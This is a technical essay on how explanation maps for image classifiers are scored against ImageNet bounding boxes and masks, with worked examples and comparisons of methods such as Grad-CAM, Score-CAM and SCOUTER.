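Explanation precision adds up map values, so a few very large ones can determine the result. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 30 of them in the box, and every pixel has the value 1 except one in the box, which has the value 100. The box then contains 129 out of a total of 199, for a score of 0.65, although the map is flat everywhere except at one point. If the large value were outside the box, the score would be 30/199, or 0.15. If its position were chosen at random, the expected score would be 0.30, the chance level. Extreme values therefore don't raise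 a method's score on average, but they make it depend on where a handful of pixels fall, much as in the pointing game.

*Restricting the Flow* rejected explanation precision because a few pixels with extreme values can dominate the sum. With a ResNet-50, this put plain gradients first among all the methods compared. Another test in the paper gives reason to doubt that ranking. It covers a picture tile by tile, once starting with the tiles that a map rates highest and once with those it rates lowest, and measures the gap between the two curves of the classifier's score. The gap was 0.002 for plain gradients, close to the 0.000 of a random map, and 0.536 for Grad-CAM.

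One remedy is to cap the values. With a cap of 5, the map in the example scores 34/104, or 0.33, close to chance. But the cap is one more setting to choose, and it would understate the peak in a map when the network really did depend mostly on one spot. Reporting the score with and without a cap shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the cap.

### Counting the highest pixels

*Restricting the Flow* replaced the sum with a count to limit the influence of extreme values. The resulting score is the share of the map's $n$ highest-valued pixels that lie in a box of $n$ pixels, which is relevance rank accuracy applied to boxes.

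The paper introduces Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), an explanation method that adds noise inside the network while trying to preserve the classification. IBA scores each area of the image by how many bits of information still pass through. The bounding-box test used 11,849 ImageNet validation images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
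| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Plain gradients | 0.259 | 0.276 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| IBA, best setting | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Plain gradients ranked first by mass on the ResNet-50 but had the lowest count of any method except random. A random selection of pixels lands in the box in proportion to the box's area, so the random score implies that the boxes filled about 16.7% of the picture on average. Correcting the ResNet-50 averages for this baseline gives 0.36 for Grad-CAM and 0.54 for IBA.

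Other papers also use the measure with its 33% limit. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) used it on more than 5,000 images, and its method scored higher than the best rival by 0.13 with a VGG19 and 0.121 with a ResNet-50. It interprets this lead as evidence that its maps agree with human cognition. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also scores methods by box accuracy on images under the same limit, but cautions that a method with a good score may still distribute credit unfaithfully among the pixels.

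The fixed number of pixels is a serious drawback for small explanations. Suppose only 3 of the 100 pixels are non-zero and all 3 lie in the 30-pixel box. The count takes these 3 and then needs 27 more from the 97 pixels tied at zero, of which 27 are in the box. If chance breaks the ties, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{30}\left(3 + 27 \cdot \frac{27}{97}\right) \approx 0.35$$

A uniform map would score 0.30, so a perfectly placed explanation, with an explanation precision of 1, scores almost the same as no explanation at all. Depending on how ties are broken, the perfectly placed explanation could score anywhere from 0.10 to 1. If the software breaks ties by position, starting at the top of the picture, the score depends on whether the object is near the top. Real maps often have faint values instead of exact zeros, and then most of the score depends on the order of values too faint to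 see in a heatmap.

Even a map that marks the object perfectly can lose points. If the object fills 18 of the 30 pixels in its box, a map that marks exactly those 18 has an expected score of 0.66, because the metric counts 30 pixels and the other 12 must come from the rest of the picture.

Counting how many of the top-ranked pixels lie in the box, at several fixed sizes, shows where a map stops being informative. The table gives explanation precision and the expected share of the top 1, 3, 10 and 30 pixels that lie in the 30-pixel box, with ties broken at random.

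| Map on 100 pixels | Explanation precision | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One pixel in the box, rest zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Three equal pixels in the box, rest zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| One pixel of 100 in the box, rest 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Value 2 throughout the box, 1 outside | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

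The last map separates the box perfectly from the background, but its precision is only 0.46 because 70 faint pixels add up to more than 30 brighter ones. The second and fourth maps have the same counts, which ignore whether the remaining values are 0 or 1, but their precision differs. For small explanations, the useful columns are those no larger than the explanation, because beyond that size the count depends only on how ties are broken or where faint values lie.

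The power disturbance experiments show a similar disagreement on real maps. Chen and colleagues computed IoU after keeping as many of the highest samples as the disturbance contained. For any single record, this IoU ranks maps in the same order as the count. Occlusion had the best IoU on the seven shorter disturbance types, at 0.300. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered inputs, scored 0.225. But LIME was far ahead of occlusion on explanation precision, at 0.409 against 0.147. Chen and colleagues attribute this to LIME's ability to concentrate its relevance without marking the full event.

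They also tried replacing the average of the five networks' occlusion maps with a low quantile, which is close to the smallest of the five values at each moment. This keeps the parts on which the networks agree, mainly the core of the disturbance, and suppresses its edges, so the map becomes smaller and more concentrated. As a result, precision rose from 0.147 to 0.193, but IoU fell from 0.299 to 0.273 because the selection had to make up its fixed number of samples from elsewhere.

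The IBA results may show the same effect. With ten times more weight on restricting information than in its best setting, IBA's count on the ResNet-50 dropped from 0.620 to 0.574. But the gap in the tile test also narrowed, from 0.572 to 0.534, so the maps may simply have become worse.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) criticizes the count for using only ranks and ignoring how the map's values are distributed outside the box. Its alternative, the effective heat ratio, sets thresholds at a series of quantiles of the map and, at each one, divides the sum of the values in the box by the number of pixels above the threshold. This ratio uses the map's values and covers a range of sizes, but for small explanations it can depend heavily on whether pixels equal to the threshold count. For the map with three pixels of value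 1, every quantile up to the 97th is zero. If only pixels strictly above the threshold count, the ratio is 3/3, or 1, at nearly every threshold. If pixels equal to the threshold also count, it is 3/100, or 0.03.

### Processing a map before scoring it

Most methods do not directly produce a non-negative value for every pixel, so researchers rescale the output, remove or convert negative values, and enlarge coarse grids. These steps are routine when drawing heatmaps, but each can change explanation precision.

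Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1. The division has no effect on precision, since it changes every value by the same factor. The subtraction does. In the last map of the table, it turns the 2s into 1s and the 1s into 0s, and precision jumps from 0.46 to 1. If $\varphi$ is the smallest value divided by the mean value, the new score is

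$$p' = b + \frac{p - b}{1 - \varphi}$$

Subtracting the minimum therefore increases the distance from chance by a factor of $1/(1-\varphi)$. If the box fills 30% of the picture and precision is 0.50, subtracting a minimum equal to a fifth of the mean ($\varphi = 0.2$) raises precision to 0.55. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, apply this scaling before computing the share of mass in ImageNet boxes, and the six methods they compare score within 4.7 percentage points of each other. They set negative values to zero first, so the subtraction changes only maps that are positive everywhere. But a method that produced many such maps could gain as much from the scaling as the 4.7-point gap between the best and worst of the six.

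Min-max scaling lowers the score when a map still contains negative values. In the sixteen-pixel grid with −5 at D1, it raises every zero to 5 before the division. The ten empty pixels outside the box then contain most of the mass, and precision falls from 0.80 to 0.33, not far above the chance level of 0.25. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) scales positive and negative values separately when preparing maps for visual inspection, which keeps zeros at zero.

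Taking absolute values can raise or lower explanation precision. It lowered the precision of the grid with −5 at D1 to 0.53 because that pixel lies outside the box. If the −5 were at C3, inside the box, it would raise precision from 0.80 to 13/15, or 0.87. The results in *Restricting the Flow* suggest that the treatment of signs can matter in practice even when the metric counts only the highest-scoring pixels. Saliency maps, which in their original form use the gradients' absolute values, scored 0.363 with the ResNet-50, compared with 0.259 for plain gradients.

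Dropping negative values can leave a map empty, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that its own version of the mass share is then undefined. If 10% of a method's maps are empty and the rest average 0.50, the method scores 0.50 when the empty maps are discarded and 0.45 when they count as zero. Discarding them rewards a method for failing on difficult pictures, so the number of empty maps should be reported with the score.

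Enlarging a coarse map spreads its mass across the object's edges. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet yields a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in a Grad-CAM map, as Jalwana and colleagues point out. Suppose that a single cell away from the border is active and the object fills exactly the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it. If each pixel takes the value of its cell, precision is 1. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, makes the value fall off gradually from the centre of the cell to the centres of its neighbours. Three quarters of the mass stays within the cell's width and three quarters within its height, so precision is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. If the object covers a block of several cells and the active one is in a corner of the block, precision is 0.77.

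The loss is greatest for small objects and coarse grids, so it affects methods unequally even when their maps are processed identically. A comparison between Grad-CAM and a full-resolution method therefore reflects this unequal loss as well as any difference in what the two methods found. Scoring the coarse map with and without interpolation gives a rough idea of how large the loss is. Jalwana and colleagues reduce it by running the network on enlarged copies of the image, which yield finer grids, and averaging the results.

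## ImageNet bounding boxes as stand-ins for object regions

Every score described so far needs a reference region, and for photographs it is often a box from ImageNet, a large collection of web pictures sorted into classes. Researchers usually use "ImageNet" to mean the part used in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognizing objects from 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers made this part. They needed the boxes for a task in which programs had to find an object as well as name it. Researchers later used the boxes to judge explanation maps, but the boxes suit that purpose less well.

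### How the annotators drew the boxes

Crowd workers produced the boxes in three steps. One worker drew a single box around one object, a second checked that it was the smallest box containing all visible parts of the object, and a third checked that every object of the class had a box. The organizers mixed in pictures with known answers to catch careless checkers. Boxes were drawn around only the visible parts because annotators would have disagreed about where the hidden parts were.

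The organizers tested the system on 200 pictures from each of ten categories. In 97.9% of the pictures every object had a box, and 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight. No box had an IoU below 0.5 with the correct one. Careless drawing is therefore a minor problem, at least in those ten categories.

All 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images have boxes, as do about 41% of the 1.28 million training images. The organizers kept the test annotations hidden, so evaluators of explanation maps generally use the validation images. Each image has one label and boxes for that class only. Each object of that class has its own box, which makes 64,058 boxes in the validation set, or 1.28 per image. (The paper also gives an average of 1.61 objects per image, which does not match its count of boxes.) If a map is divided equally between two dogs, an evaluator who used only one of their boxes would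 give it a precision of 0.5 instead of 1.

ImageNet objects are large, filling 35.8% of the picture when averaged over the classes, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. The 537 classes with the smallest objects also average 24.1%, which implies an average of about 49% for the other 463. A uniform map would therefore average nearly 50% precision on those 463 classes.

### What a rectangle counts as object

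Suppose a bounding box fills 36% of a picture, and a flute runs from corner to corner of the box and fills 20% of it. The flute then takes up 7.2% of the picture. The table compares three regions that a method might mark.

| Marked region | Precision, box | Precision, mask | IoU, box | IoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flute exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| The box without the flute | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
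| The whole box | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

All three regions have the same explanation precision when scored against the box. IoU is more misleading, because a region that misses the flute entirely scores four times as high as the flute's perfect outline. The IoU of a perfect outline with the box always equals the share of the box that the object fills, which is π/4, or about 0.79, for a ball and would be close to 1 for a flute lying flat. The highest possible IoU for a region within the flute therefore depends on how the flute is held.

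*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with surgical instruments. Small changes in the outline of a narrow, slanted object can make its box much larger, so one of two nearly identical predictions can pass while the other fails. Boxes are also a poor fit for objects that appear in several pieces, such as an instrument partly hidden by tissue. In one of the paper's examples, a predicted box passes at an IoU of 0.3 without touching the object.

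Correcting for chance removes only some of this error. Suppose half of a map's mass lies on the flute and the other half is spread evenly over the picture. Precision is 0.68 against the box and 0.54 against the mask, but both become 0.50 after the correction. If the second half is spread evenly over the box instead, the corrected scores are 1.00 against the box and 0.57 against the mask. The correction accounts for mass scattered over the whole picture, but the box score still counts mass just past the object's edge as correct. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's spill into this area, so box scores understate the loss that interpolation causes.

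### Subjects in the middle of the picture

In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) measured how well a method can score only because subjects tend to be centred in pictures. Their method, SMUG, looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a network's important early neurons active. They compared it with, among others, a "centre box" that covers the middle half of every picture, regardless of the picture's content or the network.

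They used a score from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. It takes the tightest rectangle around the marked region, enlarges that part of the picture to the network's input size and runs the network on it. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture and $c$ is the probability of the correct class,

$$\text{score} = \log\big(\max(a,\, 0.05)\big) - \log c$$

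Lower scores are better. On 3,304 validation images, the centre box had a median score of −0.64 and the annotators' boxes had −0.34, although the two covered about the same area on average (50.0% and 50.7% of the picture). Since the centre box always has $a = 0.5$, its median implies a confidence of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the uncropped picture. Removing the outer half of the picture therefore barely reduced the network's confidence. The annotators' boxes may have scored worse because enlarging a tall or wide box to a square distorts the object.

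However, the two boxes don't rank the same way in every test. In Dabkowski and Gal's own test with this score, the annotated boxes did better than the centre box. Their localization test is more troubling for anyone who relies on ImageNet boxes, because a centre box did better than two published methods. Its error rate was 46.3%, so it reached an IoU of 0.5 with an annotated box in more than half of the pictures.

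Russakovsky and colleagues estimated chance differently, by taking the box from one picture of a class and using it on the other pictures of that class. The box passed the same threshold 20.8% of the time on average, but this worked mainly for large objects, and the rate was less than 0.2% for classes such as ping-pong balls and rubber erasers.

A map that ignores the picture's content can also score well on explanation precision. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) uses a centred Gaussian as a baseline, with values that are highest in the middle of every picture and fall smoothly towards the edges. For a box whose sides are 60% as long as the picture's, and which therefore fills 36% of the area, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of a quarter of the picture's side has a precision of 0.65 if the box is in the middle and 0.44 if it is in a corner. Both are above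 the 0.36 of a uniform map, because a box of that size always contains the centre of the picture. A map with one bright pixel in the centre would have a precision of 1 in both cases.

Annotated boxes are also far larger than the part of the picture a network needs. Sahoo and colleagues searched each picture for the rectangle with the best score, and these rectangles covered only 8.9% of the picture on average. They often contained a distinctive detail, such as a typewriter's keyboard. But enlarging a rectangle can make the network respond to something it hardly used in the full picture. In a picture containing a large and a small copy of the same cat, the network's confidence was 0.84 with both cats, 0.83 with only the large one, and 0.15 with only the small one, yet the search picked the small one.

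### Choosing pictures and moving the boxes

Researchers try to reduce these effects by leaving some pictures out. Wang and colleagues observed that objects in the validation set often fill most of the picture, so for their Score-CAM experiments they drew 500 random pictures with one box and an object filling at most half the picture. *Restricting the Flow* set a stricter limit of 33%. Sahoo and colleagues set no size limit but kept only pictures that their network classified correctly.

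A size limit lowers the chance level, but it also changes the mix of classes. T-shirts, spider webs and manhole covers fill more than half of the picture on average, so a 50% limit removes many of their pictures. Requiring a single box avoids having to combine boxes, but it leaves untested whether a map highlights all the objects when there are several. Keeping only correct classifications makes it more likely that the network used the object. It also removes the pictures the network got wrong, which are often the ones people most want explained. Each network is then scored on its own set of pictures, so the scores of two networks are comparable only on pictures that both got right.

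The way the input is prepared can change the chance level, even for the same pictures. Box coordinates refer to the original photograph, but many networks take a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues resize each picture to that square, which leaves the box's share of the area unchanged. Another common method shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a 224 by 224 square from the centre. This keeps 57% of the area of a 500 by 375 photograph. A centred box that filled 36% of the photograph then fills 63% of the square, so the chance level rises from 0.36 to 0.63. Cropping may be part of the reason why the boxes in Sahoo and colleagues' sample are so large.

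The evaluator has to shrink, shift and trim the box to match the shrunken and cropped image. With the original coordinates, a map that exactly filled the true box in this example would have a precision of only 0.41. The crop also removes a strip of about 17% of the width from each side, and an object that lies entirely within one of these strips has no reference region.

### Masks for the same photographs

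Masks now exist for most of the validation set. In *Rethinking Localization Map*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2020) outlined the objects in 44,271 images and excluded the other 5,729, in which the object's pixels were ambiguous. They also compared methods for locating objects with a network trained only on class labels. The basic method is the class activation map (CAM). The other four in the table below change the network's training so that it highlights more of the object.

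The box test draws a rectangle around the largest bright area of the map and counts how often the rectangle's IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.5. The first mask test reports the IoU between the map and the mask at the best threshold. The second reports average precision, which depends on how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels. The mask results are percentages for the 21,120 images that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing.

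| Method | Rank, box test | Best IoU, mask (rank) | Average precision, mask (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaS | 1 | 51.44 (3) | 71.07 (2) |
| ACoL | 2 | 51.90 (1) | 68.64 (5) |
| CutMix | 3 | 50.97 (4) | 70.45 (4) |
| SPG | 4 | 51.76 (2) | 71.53 (1) |
| CAM | 5 | 50.13 (5) | 71.06 (3) |

The ranking changes between boxes and masks, but the IoU values are so close that the order means little. (The paper's introduction gives a third order for the masks, which its own results contradict.) The box test also reduces each map to a rectangle, unlike the mask test, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change comes from the reference region.

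The choice of metric mattered more. Against the same masks, ACoL has the best IoU and the worst average precision. It erases the strongest regions during training to force the network to find more of the object, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes the maps include background. Such maps would cover more of the object, which helps IoU, but would separate it less cleanly from its surroundings. Evaluators who use masks instead of boxes still have to decide whether coverage matters.

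Gao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, produced a second set of masks, ImageNet-S, for 39,842 validation images in 919 classes. They left out classes such as "bookshop" and "valley", which have no clear outline. Annotators enlarged the images and placed 400 to 500 points around the objects in each. They also marked doubtful areas so that evaluators could skip them. Because they outlined every object from the 919 classes, not just the labelled one, an evaluator can see whether explanation mass outside the labelled object lies on another annotated object or on the background.

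### Wrong labels and missing ones

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. They checked whether the labelled object was in the picture, but not whether the picture also showed objects from other classes. In ImageNet-S, 3,415 images (8.6%) contain more than one of the 919 classes.

Gao and colleagues started from labels that other researchers had already revised, and still found 296 images with a wrong label and 942 with a missing one. They checked classes that tend to appear together, such as spiders and spider webs, and images for which strong classifiers confidently predicted a class that was not among the image's labels. This search would have missed mistakes that the classifiers shared with the annotators, so the true numbers are probably higher.

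These problems matter most when an evaluator explains the network's own answer but uses the box of the official label. If a picture is labelled "spider" and the network answers "spider web", a map that marks the web gets low precision, although the network and the map may both be right. If the label is "spider web" and the network answers "spider", a map that marks the spider lies inside the web's box and gets perfect precision, although the box is for the wrong class. Explaining the labelled class avoids the mismatch, unless the label itself is wrong. Every method is tested on the same pictures, so I expect such errors to change the methods' scores more than their ranking.

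### Evidence outside the box

Most photographs of trains also show rails, and a network may use the rails as evidence, much as the bicycle classifier used the rider. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) notes that high values in irrelevant areas may come from a poor explanation method or a flawed network, and that it is hard to tell which. But rails are relevant because they make a train more likely, and there is nothing wrong with using them to sort holiday photographs.

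Rails become a shortcut when the answer should depend on the train itself. A network that monitors a level crossing and detects trains by the rails would report a train on an empty track. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow, so a classifier could identify every polar bear by the snow alone. They suggest testing it on pictures of snow without bears and of bears without snow. For trains, the corresponding pictures would be an empty track and a locomotive in a museum hall. If the network labels the first "train" and misses the second, it is using the rails in place of the train. If it classifies both correctly, with only slightly lower confidence for the museum picture, it is using the rails as supporting evidence.

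Explanation precision cannot replace this test, because the mass on the rails could be the same in both cases. The boxes also favor the object over its context. Russakovsky and colleagues say the localization task was added to the challenge to reward programs that learn what the object looks like rather than its context. It is reasonable to expect this of a classifier, but not of an explanation map.

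Misplaced maps occur in many classes. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (2016) uses a small amount of extra annotation to correct where a network locates objects. The correction affected 182 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and changed the localization score by at least 5% in 79 of them, mostly for the better.

A box can also hide a classifier's reliance on background, because it includes areas such as the rails under a train or the snow between a bear's legs. A map that marked only that patch of snow would have a precision of 1 against the box and 0 against a segmentation mask, so masks are better for finding classifiers that rely on the surroundings. But masks still depend on what annotators count as part of the object. For a related detection task, the organizers of the ImageNet challenge replaced PASCAL VOC's "potted plant" with "flower pot" because annotators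 could not mark potted plants consistently. The change made the leaves context instead of part of the object.

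## Comparisons of explanation methods on photographs

Researchers have used explanation precision with ImageNet bounding boxes to compare more than twenty explanation methods. Most published results date from 2019 to 2024 and come from convolutional networks, so they are a poor guide to the best method today. They are still useful for judging the metric, because several papers tested the same methods under different conditions.

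### SCOUTER and its penalty on size

Li and colleagues developed SCOUTER in 2020 and published it in 2021. The network first turns a picture into a coarse grid of non-negative features. Each class has a learned vector, called a slot, which gives every cell of the grid an attention value between 0 and 1. If $a_{c,i}$ is the attention of class $c$ at cell $i$ and $f_i$ is the sum of the features there, then

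$$\text{score}_c = \sum_i a_{c,i}\, f_i$$

A class can get a high score only if its attention is high somewhere. The explanation is the attention map, enlarged to the size of the picture. The map leaves out the features $f_i$, so a cell with high attention but weak features looks more important than it is.

Training minimizes the usual classification error plus a penalty on all attention values:

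$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i a_{c,i}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives smaller maps. Li and colleagues trained SCOUTER on the first 100 ImageNet classes by ID number, all of them animals, and training became unstable when they added more. They used the bounding boxes to approximate the object regions. For the other methods, they trained a second network with the same backbone (ResNeSt 26) and an ordinary final layer. The comparison is therefore partly between two networks, only one of which was trained to rely on small areas. The two had similar accuracy, 79.9% for SCOUTER with $\lambda = 10$ and 80.8% for the ordinary network.

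Three of the other methods compared are perturbation methods. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability the model assigns to the masked image. Extremal perturbation searches for the region of a given area that best preserves the classification, while I-GOS searches for a small region whose removal lowers the class score most. The maps are not binary, so the size given in the table is the mean map value.

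| Method | Size | Precision | Deletion (lower is better) | IoU ceiling | Soft IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.156 | 0.849 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.072 | 0.849 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.048 | 0.926 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.776 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| RISE | 0.335 | 0.557 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.146 | 0.894 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
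| I-GOS | 0.051 | 0.847 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated by applying the ceiling $e/g$ and the soft IoU formula to the published averages. Li and colleagues do not report the size of their boxes, so the estimates rest on the assumption that every box fills 36% of its picture, which is about the ImageNet average.

Under that assumption, RISE has the worst precision but the best IoU, which is barely above the 0.36 of a map that marks the whole picture. SCOUTER with $\lambda = 10$ has the best precision and an IoU of 0.12. The method with the best IoU depends on the assumed box size. If the boxes filled 24% of the picture, it would be extremal perturbation, with 0.51. The two smallest maps would still have the lowest IoUs, 0.18 for SCOUTER at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.17 for I-GOS, both below the 0.24 of the whole-picture map.

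Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 halved the size of the maps but left precision unchanged, so precision does not simply reward small maps here. Among maps of about 5%, SCOUTER had much higher precision than I-GOS (0.926 against 0.847), but at about 15%, extremal perturbation had higher precision than SCOUTER (0.894 against 0.849). SCOUTER's advantage in precision therefore depends on map size.

Shrinking a map can lower its precision. Li and colleagues also trained a version of SCOUTER that marks the evidence against a class, and scored its maps for the class least similar to the true one. They used the same boxes, since the evidence that a hen is not a shark should lie on the hen. Precision rose from 0.824 at $\lambda = 1$ to 0.894 at $\lambda = 3$, then fell to 0.810 at $\lambda = 10$, where the mean map value was only 0.022.

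The methods rank differently again on the deletion test. Extremal perturbation had the second-best precision in the table but the worst deletion score. Li and colleagues explain that its regions cover parts of the foreground object, which is enough for high precision. SCOUTER's best deletion score came at $\lambda = 3$. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 added 7.7 points of precision but worsened the deletion score from 0.14 to 0.27, while the insertion score stayed at about 0.765.

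### Shrinking a map with a threshold

Setting the low values of a finished map to zero makes it smaller, which might make a special training penalty unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested this by removing all values below 0.2 from the maps of SS-CAM, a smoothed variant of Score-CAM.

| Map | Size | Precision | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-CAM | 0.106 | 0.790 | 0.714 | 0.457 |
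| SS-CAM, cut at 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.824 | 0.601 | 0.778 |

Precision rose by 3.4 points while both tests of faithfulness got worse. Anyone who looked only at precision would have recorded an improvement.

The averages also allow a rough estimate of what the threshold removed. The mass inside the box fell from 0.106 × 0.790, or 0.084 per pixel of the picture, to 0.041. The total fell by 0.057, so about three quarters of the lost mass had been inside the box. Precision rose only because a slightly smaller share of the removed mass than of the remaining mass was inside the box. With a box covering 36% of the picture, soft IoU would have halved from 0.22 to 0.11. It would have moved in the same direction as the faithfulness tests here, because the cut removed evidence along with background.

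However, part of the drop in faithfulness is an artefact of tied pixel values. Insertion and deletion depend on the order of the pixels, and a threshold does not change the order of those above it. Every surviving value is at least 0.2 and the mean is 0.050, so on average at most a quarter of the pixels survive. The deletion curves of the original and thresholded maps should coincide until those pixels have been removed. The remaining pixels in the thresholded map are all tied, so the software removes them in an arbitrary order. SCOUTER's attention values are never exactly zero, so its maps still rank every pixel, even those too faint to see.

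The faint part of the SS-CAM map carried information about the classifier, since ranking its pixels gave much better results than ordering them arbitrarily. But the experiment does not show that the surviving pixels were a worse explanation than SCOUTER's. Comparing the methods after the same small share of pixels, say 5%, would test that directly.

### E-SCOUTER and the full set of classes

Wang and colleagues extended the method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in 2024 under the name E-SCOUTER. They stabilized training by dividing each class's attention values by their sum plus one. On 10,000 random validation images with a ResNet-50, E-SCOUTER had precisions of 0.720, 0.739 and 0.746 for $\lambda$ = 1, 3 and 10. Among the other methods, Score-CAM had the highest precision at 0.713, and Grad-CAM had 0.685.

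The gain from a larger $\lambda$ was much smaller than before, and the maps were much larger. With $\lambda = 10$, the mean map value for the correct class was 0.286, about six times SCOUTER's 0.048. The new division may be the reason, because it changes the penalty from $S$ to $S/(S+1)$, where $S$ is the sum of a class's attention. Halving $S$ from 20 to 10 used to halve the penalty, but now lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.91, so the penalty does little to shrink large maps during training.

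When Wang and colleagues trained both versions on 200 classes, the original SCOUTER was slightly more precise than E-SCOUTER (0.752 against 0.739). SCOUTER also had the better deletion score, while E-SCOUTER had the better insertion score. SCOUTER's precision was 17 points lower than in the 2021 experiment, which used the same $\lambda$ but a different backbone and half as many classes.

Extremal perturbation changed even more, from 0.894, near the top of the earlier comparison, to 0.530, the lowest score in the later one. RISE barely changed, scoring 0.557 and then 0.556. A change in the size of the boxes would probably have affected RISE's score too, so the cause is more likely to be the network or extremal perturbation's settings, such as the area of the region it searches for. Wang and colleagues do not list the sizes of the rival methods' maps, which would help to identify the cause.

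Precision and insertion also move in opposite directions in E-SCOUTER. As $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10, insertion fell from 0.703 to 0.680, although deletion improved from 0.137 to 0.118. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how concentrated the evidence is. Removing a small decisive area quickly lowers the classifier's confidence, but restoring that confidence requires more of the image than that area.

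E-SCOUTER also led in the same comparison on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with masks, with a precision of 0.703 at $\lambda = 10$ against 0.663 for the best rival. Its lead therefore does not depend on the background that bounding boxes include.

### Score-CAM and its successors

The first of these comparisons comes from the 2019 paper on Score-CAM, in which a different Wang and colleagues tried to avoid gradients. Grad-CAM weights each activation grid of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score. Score-CAM instead enlarges each grid to the size of the picture, uses it as a mask, and runs the classifier on the masked picture. The resulting class probability determines the grid's weight.

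In the paper's test on 500 pictures, Score-CAM had 63.7% of its mass in the bounding box. An optimized mask was second with 56.1%, followed by Grad-CAM++ with 49.3%, Grad-CAM with 48.1%, plain gradients with 41.3%, and RISE with 36.3%.

Several later methods changed how the weights are set. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scores each cell of the layer instead of weighting whole grids. The score is the cell's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, estimated by adding the cells in thousands of random orders and averaging how much each one changes the class probability when added. *IS-CAM* (Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) keeps Score-CAM's masks but averages the class score over a series of mask strengths. LIFT-CAM (Jung and Oh, 2021) approximates the Shapley value of each whole grid with a single backward pass.

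Each of these papers reports explanation precision on ImageNet for its own new method and for Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. The table also includes the two SCOUTER papers and gives all scores in percent.

| Source | New method | Pictures | Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Score-CAM | 500, one box, object at most half | VGG-16 | 48.1 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
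| Zheng and colleagues | Shap-CAM | same limits | VGG-16 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| Naidu and colleagues | IS-CAM | 2,000, no limits stated | VGG-16 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Jung and Oh | LIFT-CAM | 1,000, no limits stated | VGG-16 | 47.8 | 51.1 | 52.4 |
| Li and colleagues | SCOUTER | 100 animal classes | ResNeSt 26 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 92.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | E-SCOUTER | 10,000, no limits stated | ResNet-50 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 74.6 |

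Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM by 15.6 points in its own paper. The other five papers did not reproduce this lead, and their differences ranged from −0.4 to 3.4 points. Zheng and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.2 points, although they describe the same restrictions on the images and use the same type of network as the Score-CAM paper.

### Why Grad-CAM scores 40% in one paper and 78% in another

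Grad-CAM's score ranges from 40.0% to 77.6% across the six papers, even though the method is the same in each. A score of 60% would be higher than any in the LIFT-CAM paper but lower than Grad-CAM's in the E-SCOUTER paper.

Chance in the choice of pictures explains little of this. If precision typically varied by 25 points from picture to picture, an average over 500 pictures would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 8-point gap between the Score-CAM and Shap-CAM papers is at least five times the standard error of such a difference. (The Shap-CAM paper mentions both 500 and 2,000 pictures, but a larger sample would make the gap harder to explain.)

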